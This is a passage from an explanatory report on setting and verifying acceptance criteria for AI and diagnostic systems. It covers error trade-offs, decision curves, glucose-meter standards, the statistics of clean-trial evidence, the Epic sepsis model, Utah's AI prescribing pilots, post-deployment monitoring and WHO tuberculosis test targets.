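The figure of 32 applies to the lowest-risk patients whom a GP should refer, and most referred patients have a higher risk. According to Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025), about 6% of urgent referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis, or roughly 16 needless referrals per cancer. Setting the exchange rate from this average would give a found cancer half the value that NICE gives it.

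Among 10,000 urgently referred patients, 600 of them with cancer, the skin-cancer detector described earlier (95% sensitivity and 70% specificity) would miss 30 cancers and save 6,580 people without cancer an appointment with a specialist. That is 219 appointments saved for each cancer missed. If missing one cancer is as bad as 32 unnecessary appointments, which is NICE's rate, using the detector is clearly better than having specialists see everybody. Above 219 appointments per missed cancer, it is worse. However, NICE chose its rate for a different decision. A patient whom the software has cleared may ignore a growing mole for longer than one whom the GP never referred, which would justify a higher rate.

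### Asking patients

Patients may value finding a cancer much more than NICE does. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals about screening for bowel cancer by CT scan. Participants chose between a standard scan, which found 85% of cancers, and an enhanced scan, which found 95% but usually raised more false alarms. The researchers varied the number of false alarms to find how many each person would accept before going back to the standard scan.

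For every 5,000 people screened, the enhanced scan would find one more cancer. The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false positives to find that cancer, and the median professional accepted 1,250. For polyps, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, patients accepted 22 extra false positives per extra polyp found, and professionals accepted 6.

These numbers are hard to take literally. The researchers told patients that a false positive meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, and that about one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, doing 4,250 colonoscopies to find one extra cancer would cause eight or nine perforations. The answers also depended on how the question was presented. Of 47 people who at first accepted even the highest number of false alarms offered, 16 changed their minds after seeing slides that stressed the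 harms.

A larger survey, *Preferences for cancer investigation* by Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues, found much the same. It gave 3,469 people at English general practices descriptions of symptoms with a stated risk of cancer, and 88% wanted to be tested. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* reports that 87% wanted the test at a 1% risk and 89% at a 10% risk. Anyone who wants a test at a 1% risk is accepting at least 99 needless tests per cancer. But a tenfold increase in risk made almost no difference, so many participants may have been reacting to the word "cancer" more than to the number. Participants in *Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice*, however, were more inclined to decline a test when the risk was low.

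Together, the studies suggest that patients would accept more false alarms than NICE does, but they don't support a precise figure. They also don't settle whose figure should be used, since the patients surveyed were not paying for the extra appointments.

### What if people disagree about the exchange rate?

People often don't need to agree on an exchange rate, because the same option can be best across a wide range of rates. A decision curve shows whether it is by plotting net benefit against the threshold p, with one line for each option, including acting on everybody and acting on nobody.

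The first step is to choose a range of reasonable thresholds. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a urologist who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which is a threshold risk of 10%. Some of the urologist's colleagues would go down to 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should go below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer should be higher than that. Some older patients might agree to a biopsy only if their risk were at least 15%, but few would refuse one if it were above 20%. The reasonable range is therefore 5% to 20%.

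For the 100 men in the earlier example, the results at three points in this range are as follows.

| Threshold p | Needless biopsies accepted per cancer | Net benefit per 100 men, biopsy everybody | Net benefit per 100 men, biopsy if marker is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| 10% | 9 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
| 20% | 4 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

The two lines cross at about 11%. Below that, biopsying everybody is better, and above it the marker is better, so two urologists could disagree about the marker and both be right by their own values. Vickers and colleagues also plot a hypothetical statistical model that does better than both options across the whole range, so both urologists could adopt it without settling their disagreement.

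This suggests an acceptance criterion that doesn't depend on one exact exchange rate. The parties agree on a range of thresholds, and the system passes if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range. If it is best in only part of the range, Vickers and colleagues would usually call its benefit unproven, or limit its use to settings where people's preferences fall in that part. The skin-cancer detector has a higher net benefit than having specialists see everybody or nobody at any exchange rate between about 5 and 219 needless appointments per cancer. A doctor who would accept 20 and one who would accept 100 can therefore agree to use it. Somebody who applied the rates from the bowel-cancer survey, where even the professionals accepted 1,250, would reject it and have specialists see everybody.

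Evaluators have to choose the range of thresholds before they see the results. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) gives the example of a cancer model that does well only at thresholds of 25% to 50%. Typical thresholds for a biopsy are around 10%, where this model does more harm than biopsying everybody, but some researchers would still recommend using it at thresholds of 25% to 50%.

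Some real models fail this test. Vickers and colleagues cite a British comparison of two models for predicting heart disease. At one widely used cut-off, the well-established Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less, so doctors would have done at least as well by treating nobody. QRISK, developed on British patients, had a higher net benefit.

### When some errors are worse than others

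So far we have treated all false positives as equally bad, and all misses as equally bad. That doesn't work for a system that outputs a number, because how much an error matters depends on its size and on the true value. Glucose meters are the best-developed example. If the true value is 140 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a reading that is 25% too high makes little difference to a person with diabetes. If the true value is 65, which is dangerously low, the same percentage error gives a reading of 81, which looks normal.

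In 1987 Clarke and colleagues dealt with this by drawing an error grid, a chart of the meter's reading against the true value. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* describes its five zones:

- A: the reading is within 20% of the true value
- B: the error is larger but would not lead to the wrong treatment
- C: the error would lead to unnecessary treatment
- D: the reading looks normal when glucose is dangerously high or low
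- E: the reading is high when glucose is low, or the reverse, so the patient would do the opposite of what is needed.

The borders between zones are value judgements, and later versions of the grid drew on the judgement of more people. Parkes and colleagues surveyed 100 endocrinologists for a grid published in 2000. It has separate charts for type 1 and type 2 diabetes because, as *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring* explains, people with type 2 can tolerate larger errors. A grid may be wrong for patients its makers did not have in mind. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* points out that nobody has made one for newborns.

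A grid becomes a criterion when someone sets how many readings may fall in each zone. The international standard ISO 15197:2013 requires 99% of readings to be in zones A and B of the Parkes grid, according to *Accuracy of a flash glucose monitoring system in dogs with diabetic ketoacidosis*, a veterinary study that used the rule. The rule has a gap because the remaining 1% could all be in zone C or all in zone E.

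The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) is more detailed. It covers sensors that people wear for days at a time and that can send readings directly to an automated insulin pump. The requirements for adults change with the glucose reading.

| Monitor's reading | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | more than 85% within 15 mg/dL of the blood value | more than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
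| 70 to 180 mg/dL | more than 70% within 15% | more than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | more than 80% within 15% | more than 99% within 40% |

Each percentage applies to the lower end of a confidence interval. More than 87% of all readings must also be within 20% of the blood value. The requirement for small errors is loosest in the middle range, presumably because a modest error there rarely changes what the patient does.

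The most dangerous errors have their own rules. In the study, no reading may be below 70 when the true value is above 180, or above 180 when the true value is below 70. These are the kind of errors in zone E. A patient whose glucose is falling quickly may need sugar even if the current value is fine, so no more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising when it is falling fast, or the reverse.

*Importance of FDA-Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitors to Ensure Accuracy* (Klonoff, Gabbay and colleagues, 2024) calls this the strictest accuracy standard of any regulator and lists six monitors that met it. With some other monitors, patients must confirm a reading with a finger-prick test before acting on it, so they have a chance to catch an error, but an insulin pump has no such check.

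The order doesn't explain how the FDA arrived at 70% or 85%, so readers can't tell what exchange rates are behind them. The structure is still worth copying for AI systems that estimate quantities. In the test of the cargo-deck system, for example, an estimate outside the acceptable range counted as wrong whether it was too high or too low. If an overestimate could send a ship out with containers that won't fit, while an underestimate only wastes some space, the criterion should limit overestimates more strictly.

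### Objections

Some people reject any exchange rate because they think certain harms can't be compared. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise this objection to weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. Many patients seem to agree. In Boone and colleagues' study, 38% of patients chose the scan that found more cancers however many false alarms came with it, compared with 6% of professionals.

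The standard reply is that the choice can't be avoided. A health service has to refer patients at some level of risk, and any level, even one chosen by habit, implies an exchange rate. Someone who would accept any number of false alarms to find one more cancer would have no use for a scan, because sending everybody straight to colonoscopy would find more cancers.

The reply is right that every cut-off implies a rate, but that doesn't show that the rate measures something real about the two harms, or that only one rate is correct. People who think the harms are incomparable can still use the calculation to see that a proposal would mean 30 missed cancers and 6,580 saved appointments. They can then decide whether that is acceptable without believing that one cancer "equals" some number of appointments.

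A more practical objection is that nobody knows the costs of errors. Vickers and colleagues answer that a prediction is useless without some idea of them. A model that gives a man a 40% risk of cancer can't help him decide whether to have a biopsy if nobody can say whether 40% is high or low. Leaving the costs out of an evaluation doesn't avoid weighting the errors, because accuracy has a weighting built in, and so does the AUROC, as *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes.

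This answer is convincing for cancer, where doctors have decades of experience with biopsies. It is weaker for new uses of AI, where there may be no existing practice to infer a rate from. The range of reasonable rates may then be so wide that the system is the best option at some rates and harmful at others. This result still shows the buyer which cost to investigate before deciding.

Averages can also hide who is harmed. Suppose a system screens 8,000 people from a majority group and 2,000 from a minority group, that 1% of each group has the disease, and that finding one case is worth 19 false alarms.

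| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Cases found | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| False alarms | 396 | 297 | 693 |
| Net benefit, in cases found | +55 | −6 | +50 |

A system can look good overall even though a minority would be better off without it. The remedy is to calculate net benefit separately for each group and require the system to pass in all of them. The FDA similarly asks for evidence that glucose monitors are about as accurate in children as in adults, or a justification for not having that evidence. Separate results are harder to obtain for small groups, and they don't help when the people harmed by the errors are not the ones who benefit.

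People within a group also want different things. NICE's committee noted that many prostate cancers grow slowly and that some people might prefer to avoid invasive tests, so it told GPs to consider personal preferences. A hospital can buy a system based on its average net benefit and still let each patient decline a biopsy.

Rare disasters cause a different problem because they can outweigh all other errors in the calculation. Suppose ordinary errors cost an average of 0.05 units per case, and a disaster costs a million. If disasters happen once in 10 million cases, they add 0.1 units per case, more than all the ordinary errors together. If they happen once in 100 million cases, they add only 0.01. No test on a few thousand cases could distinguish these two rates, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess about how often disasters happen.

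It is better to leave such errors out of the average and give them their own limit, as the FDA does with readings that show high glucose when it is actually low. Staying within that limit in a study doesn't prove that the error will never happen, so safeguards matter too. For example, a maximum dose on an insulin pump limits the damage from a wrong reading, however often wrong readings occur.

Finally, a trade that brings a net benefit may still be wrong because it violates someone's rights. Net benefit counts only correct and incorrect flags, which leaves out other things people care about. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study with British citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who consider a question in depth. When they had to choose between a more accurate system and one that could explain its decisions, 86% to 92% chose accuracy in healthcare, but in criminal justice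 the preference was reversed. Someone facing a criminal charge has a claim to know the reasons for a decision, even if a system that can't explain itself would make fewer errors.

The formula can't show that a right exists, so we have to identify rights beforehand and use them as conditions that rule some systems out. They may also change the calculation for the systems that remain. Suppose a benefits office wants to stop payments as soon as software flags a claim as fraudulent. If claimants have a right to a hearing first, the office can't use the software in that way, whatever its net benefit. With a hearing, a false flag might mean a letter and an anxious afternoon for an innocent claimant instead of the loss of a month's income. That harm is much smaller, so the same software might be acceptable.

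## How much evidence shows that a criterion has been met, and for how long does it hold?

A test can only raise or lower confidence that a system reaches the level a hospital or regulator requires. However carefully that level was set, someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough.

### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that deciding how much evidence is enough is partly an ethical judgment. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

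Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is rather than accept or reject it. They should leave that decision to others, because people use the same finding for different purposes, and an error does more harm in some uses than in others. On this view, someone who tests a melanoma detector would report, say, a 97% chance that it misses fewer than 5% of melanomas, and each hospital would decide whether 97% is enough.

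Rudner had already considered a view of this kind, and answered that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the claim that the probability is correct. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, answers more practically that scientists have to make value judgements before they have any probability to report. Douglas cites studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, in which pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Whoever classifies a borderline slide is choosing which error to risk. Experts who label the images for a test of a melanoma detector make the same choice. If they count doubtful lesions as harmless, a detector that ignores those lesions gets a better score.

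In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Henschen disagrees in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, and argues that Douglas and others have not refuted Jeffrey. Henschen also defends an objection by Isaac Levi, who held that deciding what to do requires value judgements but deciding what to believe does not.

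The dispute has limited bearing on acceptance criteria, because switching on a detector is a decision about what to do, and even Levi's view allows values to influence such decisions. Jeffrey's division of labour is also good practice for test reports. If the tester publishes the number of cases, the number of errors and the rules for labelling, more and less cautious hospitals can each apply their own standard.

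### 300 clean trials for a limit of 1%

Suppose a buyer will accept a system only if it fails in less than 1% of cases. If the true failure rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is about 5%. A buyer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

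If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

The choice of 95% is a judgement about inductive risk. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more trials, while lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

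The rule of three also works when a system makes no errors in a test, where bootstrapping fails. If the cargo-deck system had got all 42 images right, every new sample drawn from those results would have been perfect too, and the bootstrap interval would have run from 100% to 100%. The rule of three would have given an error rate of up to about 7%.

A buyer can allow some failures if the test is larger. The following table shows roughly how many trials are needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

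| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Highest failure rate in a passing test | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 22% |
| 1 | 475 | 0.21% | 31% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 0.48% | 57% |
| 10 | 1,700 | 0.59% | 76% |

All four tests protect the buyer equally well, but the smaller ones are more likely to reject a good system. A system with half the allowed failure rate would still fail the 300-trial test 78% of the time, so a developer who is confident in a product should want a large test.

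### Why the average is not enough

Many buyers only check whether the measured rate meets the threshold. Suppose a clinic wants a detector that misses at most 5% of melanomas, and tests one on 20 melanomas. A detector that really misses 10% has a 39% chance of missing at most one of the 20, which would meet the clinic's limit. If the developer can run three such tests and report the best, the chance rises to about 77%.

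If the clinic requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below 5%, a system can't pass a test on 20 melanomas, because even if it misses none, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The smallest test it could pass has 59 melanomas, with none missed. This rule makes the developer collect more data to reduce the uncertainty, whereas the simpler rule leaves patients with the risk that the true miss rate is higher than the test showed.

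Only actual melanomas count towards those 59. In a group where 0.2% of people have melanoma, a tester would have to examine about 29,500 people to find 59 cases. Developers therefore usually test on collections with a much higher proportion of cancers than in a clinic, which is cheaper but makes the test less like ordinary use.

### When no test is long enough

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. They started from the death rate for human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* notes that those miles must be free of failures,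 which here means deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

That requirement assumes a perfect record, and the cars have to drive much further if deaths occur. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are more common, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. But a car that rarely causes minor injuries could still have an unusual fault that kills people, so a good injury record is only indirect evidence about deaths.

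Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, called such conclusions "untenable in this form". The calculation does leave a lot out, because it uses only the number of miles and failures. Engineers may also have evidence from simulation, design analysis and closed-track tests. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, one contributor described work on how much the driving can add to claims engineers could already make before it began. Good earlier evidence can reduce the miles required, but a buyer then has to ask how good that evidence is.

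The same contributor agreed that the calculation assumes conditions stay the same, which is normally wrong, but still found it useful because if a company's record can't support its safety claim even under ideal assumptions, it can't support the claim under real conditions.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had made a more general argument about software in 1993. Aviation authorities expect the probability of a failure that would bring down an airliner to be no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

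Butler and Finelli also examined the usual ways around the problem, such as having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would very rarely fail together. But experiments had shown that separate teams make some of the same mistakes, and measuring how often the versions fail together would take as much testing as before. The same argument applies to a company that uses one AI model to check another, since both may have learned the same error from similar data.

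Testing such systems is still useful because it can show that a failure rate is too high and find faults that engineers can fix. But it can't provide the last several orders of magnitude of confidence. That has to come from the design, such as a simple mechanism that limits the damage whatever the software does. If nobody can build one, nobody knows whether the system meets the criterion.

### What breaks the inference

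Each figure above assumes that the tester drew cases independently from the population of cases the system will handle in use and fixed the rules in advance.

Errors are often dependent. Suppose a tester has 300 skin images, ten from each of 30 patients. If the software misreads one image of an unusual lesion, it will probably misread others of the same lesion. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors on the same patient, the 300 images provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. If the software makes no errors on the test, its highest plausible failure rate is then about 5.5% instead of 1%. Repeated runs of an AI agent on the same few tasks have the same problem.

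Small subgroups cause a related problem. If a detector makes no mistakes on 1,000 people, its overall failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But if only 30 of those people have black skin, the test can't rule out a failure rate of almost 10% for people with black skin. To support the 0.3% claim for them too, the tester would need another 970 people with black skin.

Choosing the rules after seeing the results can make it much more likely that a system passes by luck. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has only a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test. If the developer makes ten versions that are no better than each other, tests each one and submits one that passes, the chance of getting at least one pass is about 40%. The chance of passing also rises when a developer keeps adding cases until the interval looks good, or drops difficult images afterwards as "unrepresentative". The buyer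 can prevent most of this by fixing the sample size and the exclusions beforehand, and by asking how many versions the developer tried.

No formula can check the remaining assumption, that the test population resembles the population the system is used on. A confidence interval covers only the random error from sampling the test population.

### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known example is the electronic records company Epic's model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent evaluation in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

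They looked at 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At an alert score within the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 33% |
| Specificity | 83% |
| Precision | 12% |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 1,709 of 2,552 |
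| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |

The model added even less than its sensitivity suggests, because doctors had already noticed many of the patients it flagged. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find each one.

Michigan's evaluation included so many patients that the interval around its AUROC ran only from 0.62 to 0.64, so lack of data does not explain the difference from Epic's figures. The two evaluations used different patients and different definitions of sepsis. Critics also pointed out that the model used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input, so it could score well partly by recognising patients whom doctors were already treating.

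STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 33% sensitivity describes a version that Epic has since replaced. Local training should make the model fit each hospital better, but hospitals then no longer all use the same model. A good result in Michigan is then weak evidence that the model works at a hospital in Texas, which has to run its own test.

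### Acceptance in stages

When nobody can collect enough evidence in advance, a regulator can allow limited use first and have people catch the errors. Waymo released its driverless taxis in phases, for instance, and Utah has taken this approach with AI that prescribes medicines.

A pilot by the company Nolla Health began in Utah in October 2026. Adults with acne answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from a list of approved treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the list includes only treatments applied to the skin, and that the system does not cover severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews every decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

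ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) relies on the company's description and differs in some details, mentioning two physicians in the first stage and a monthly 10% sample in the third. It also lists conditions for moving to the next stage, including 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

If the first 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the true rate. If the first 500 have none, the limit is about 0.6%. If the service later treated 100,000 people, a rate of 0.6% would mean 600 serious events.

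Even these limits are too low for the AI alone. In the first stage, a physician can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient gets it, so a clean record describes the AI and the physician together. The next 400 patients are the first to receive prescriptions that no physician has approved, and 400 clean cases give a limit of about 0.75%. The most useful result from the first stage is how many prescriptions physicians refused and how much harm those would have done.

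Meeting the 95% agreement target is also weaker evidence than it appears. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the state could allow only one disagreement in 100 cases. The target is also not very ambitious, because ASCO AI in Oncology reports that, according to Nolla, clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations.

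A target of 100% would be unreasonable, because physicians disagree among themselves. Slides from the State of Utah on an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The seriousness of the disagreements matters more than their number. Two physicians may prefer different creams, which harms nobody, but an AI that treats a skin cancer as acne could do serious harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that Doctronic rated its AI's disagreements with clinicians by medical risk, and that none was above "minor-to-moderate". Nolla's criterion would be better if it set a separate limit on serious disagreements.

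Utah has set stricter targets for a third company, Legion, whose chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with the chatbot in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and in 99% of the next 1,000. Four disagreements in the first 250 cases would pass, although the true disagreement rate could then be as high as 3.6%. With ten in the next 1,000, it could be as high as about 1.7%. The second stage therefore provides much better evidence, and it comes before clinicians start checking only a sample of cases.

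Some harms take too long to appear in a short trial. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot, partly because patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the board called for the programme's immediate suspension. The state's report after about three months mentioned no serious incidents, but three months is too short to show whether patients are staying on outdated treatments. The state wrote that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions. The pilot was also still in its first phase, in which a practitioner authorised every renewal.

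Nolla's first stage lasts at least four weeks and its second at least eight. It is sensible to set a minimum time as well as a minimum number of patients, since 100 people could sign up in a weekend. The minimum time should be long enough for the expected harms to become visible.

The final stage can miss rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous and the AI issues 1,000 a month, a 10% sample has only about a one-in-ten chance each month of including a dangerous one. Physicians also review every reported side effect, which will catch some of those the sample misses. The arrangement seems reasonable for mild acne, where most mistakes do little damage, but it would be far too weak for a drug that can kill.

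### Monitoring after acceptance

A test result justifies accepting a system only to the extent that the test matches current use, and that match deteriorates as hospitals buy new scanners, patient populations change and developers update the software. Monitoring is supposed to detect when a system no longer meets its criterion, but this is difficult because some errors are nearly invisible in ordinary use.

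In a year with 10,000 urgent referrals, the skin-cancer detector from the earlier examples, with 95% sensitivity, clears about 6,610 patients, 30 of whom have cancer. The clinic quickly finds out about false alarms because a specialist sees every flagged patient, but it may not find out about the missed cancers for months. If specialists also examined a random tenth of the cleared patients, they would find about three cancers a year at 95% sensitivity and about six if sensitivity fell to 90%. A clinic that investigated whenever it found six or more in a year would still miss that decline about 45% of the time.

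A single clinic therefore has too few cases to detect a moderate decline quickly. One solution is to pool data from many sites, as the American College of Radiology (2026), the main professional body for American radiologists, does through a registry called Assess-AI. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that the registry can help radiologists see whether a change in performance comes from a particular scanner or a new imaging protocol. When that article appeared, only four health systems were fully using the registry, and dozens more were preparing to join.

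In 2026 the College also approved a practice parameter, its term for a professional guideline, on AI in medical imaging. AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry* says the parameter covers choosing tools, evaluating them before use and monitoring them afterwards. Facilities that follow it can earn the ARCH-AI designation. Full accreditation doesn't exist yet. Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* reports the College expects its council to approve the programme in spring 2027.

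Accrediting hospitals that use AI would fill a gap, because regulators mostly assess the product. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reports that the College's leaders gave one reason for the programme as the difference between real-world performance and premarket testing. But a hospital can have excellent monitoring procedures and still set a lenient criterion.

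### Updates

A clean record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. If a developer changes the software after 3,000 clean cases, the new version strictly has no record. Developers can often argue that a change was too small to matter, but small changes to a machine learning model can alter its answers on cases unrelated to the intended improvement.

The FDA authorises plans for updates in advance, which requires manufacturers to think about re-testing before they make a change. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended modifications, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A manufacturer could, for example, plan to retrain a detector on images from a new camera and release the result only if sensitivity stays above the original limit on a fresh set of cases.

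Fresh cases matter because a test set becomes less reliable with reuse. A developer who checks every update against the same 300 images will gradually keep the changes that happen to suit those images. As in the earlier calculation about ten versions, if ten updates in a row are each just bad enough to be unacceptable, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes a 300-trial test.

### Withdrawal

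A monitoring plan needs a threshold that triggers action, a person with the authority to act, and a replacement for the system. Utah's pilots have some of this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes monthly meetings with each company to discuss the data and whether the agreement needs changing. The state has already partly withdrawn Doctronic's permission by having one drug removed from the list that its AI may renew. Nolla's permission under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) expires after twelve months, so the state has to make a new decision if it wants the service to continue.

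The trigger raises the question of inductive risk again, because somebody has to decide what happens while the evidence is unclear. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1%, the true rate has risen to 2%, and the operator may keep the system running until there is 95% confidence that the rate is above 1%. After 300 cases, the chance of having reached that confidence is only about 40%. After 1,000 cases it is about 84%, but by then the system will have failed about 20 times.

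The alternative is to suspend the system as soon as recent data give reason to doubt that it still meets the criterion, and to make the operator show that it does. This will sometimes interrupt a system that works well. For an AI that drafts meeting notes, the interruption would probably do more harm than the errors. For one that rules out cancer, a few weeks of extra appointments would do less harm than missed cases, provided that the clinic still has the specialists to see those patients. A hospital that has let its specialists go because the software replaced them can't withdraw it safely, even if monitoring shows that it is failing.

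## Why does medicine ask for different figures from screening, triage and stand-alone tools?

The World Health Organization wants new screening tests for tuberculosis to have a specificity of at least 80%, and diagnostic tests to have a specificity of more than 98%. A false positive does much more harm in diagnosis because it leads to months of treatment, whereas in screening it leads only to another test. Similar reasoning explains many, but not all, of the figures that medicine uses for AI.

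### Tuberculosis: a test followed by another test

WHO publishes target product profiles, which set minimum and optimal levels for what a new product should achieve. *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (WHO, 2025) is the current edition for screening and covers any technology, including software that reads chest X-rays. *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings* (Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for diagnostic tests.

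| Role of the test | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Optimal sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Only screening test | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% |
| One of two screening tests | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% |
| Only screening test, for places that existing tests can't reach | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% |
| Diagnostic test | 65–90% and above 98% | at least 95% and above 98% |

The screening figures come from a model of a whole screening programme. WHO wanted the programme to find at least 60% of people with TB, and at least 5% of those sent for a diagnostic test to have the disease. It chose 5% because researchers have evaluated the diagnostic tests in groups where about that share of people had TB. The minimum figures are for populations where 1% of people have TB, and the optimal figures are for populations where 0.25% do.

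Suppose 10 people in a town of 1,000 have TB. If everybody takes a diagnostic test with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, it finds 9 of the 10 but wrongly diagnoses about 20 healthy people, so about two-thirds of the diagnoses are wrong. If everybody first takes a screening test that just meets WHO's minimum of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, 207 people go on to the diagnostic test, 9 of them with TB. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the diagnostic test then finds 8 of the 9 and wrongly diagnoses only 4 people. Screening first misses about one more case and spares 16 people a needless course of treatment. At WHO's maximum prices of $3 for the screening test and $8 for a laboratory-based diagnostic test, it also cuts the town's spending on tests from $8,000 to about $4,700.

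The diagnostic test removes 98% of the screening test's false alarms, so low specificity in screening mostly means extra tests. People with a negative screening result go home without a diagnostic test, so nobody catches the missed cases. WHO therefore accepts a much lower specificity from a screening test but still wants a sensitivity of 90%. A second screening test, such as a chest X-ray, removes more of the false alarms, so WHO accepts a specificity of only 60% when two screening tests are used.

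A test with the 60% sensitivity in the third row misses 4 of the 10 cases, and WHO sees value in it only if it is cheap and can reach people whom existing tests don't. The diagnostic profile makes a similar allowance, requiring 90% sensitivity from a sputum test in a basic laboratory but only 65% from a test that needs neither sputum nor a laboratory. If everyone takes the 65% test, it finds as many cases as a 90% test that reaches 72% of people.

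### Why X-ray software needs a local threshold

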